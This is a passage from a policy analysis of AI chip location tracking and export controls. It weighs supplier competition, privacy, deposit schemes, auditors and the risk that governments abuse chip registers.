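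Buyers might also turn to suppliers outside these rules. CSIS compares chip tracking with the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have rejected or reconsidered partly because they worry that America could control it through its software. CSIS suggests that chip makers in Europe and Israel could benefit. The CAIS Action Fund replies that Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year, but that figure is outdated, since Huawei shipped 572,000 in the first half of 2026. A better reply is that Huawei can't get enough memory to meet demand in China, and that European and Israeli designers mostly depend on factories that use American tools, so BIS could apply the same rules to them. This reply will be weaker if Chinese production grows.

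Location checks based on timed replies reveal only roughly where a chip is, and nothing about the owner's data or models, though AI Frontiers notes that critics compare location checks to the Clipper Chip on privacy grounds. According to CNAS, the owner would choose whether and when to prove a chip's location. A deposit would make that choice much less free, since an owner who declined would lose $163,000 per server. Ownership registers and customer lists reveal more than location does, because a competitor could use them to work out a company's plans. An independent auditor could hold those records and tell BIS only which chips had failed a check.

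The most serious objection is that a government that knows who owns every large group of chips, and can stop the owner from buying more, could use that power against a political opponent or an ally in a trade dispute. Courts could review forfeited deposits and refused licences, but foreign buyers would have to trust American courts. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that verification can't physically prevent a violation and has to rely on outside penalties, such as blocking further sales. This limits a government's power over lawful owners, who could lose money or future supplies in a dispute but would keep their computers running. However, the people most likely to misuse chips could also keep running them, and they are the least likely to care about sanctions.
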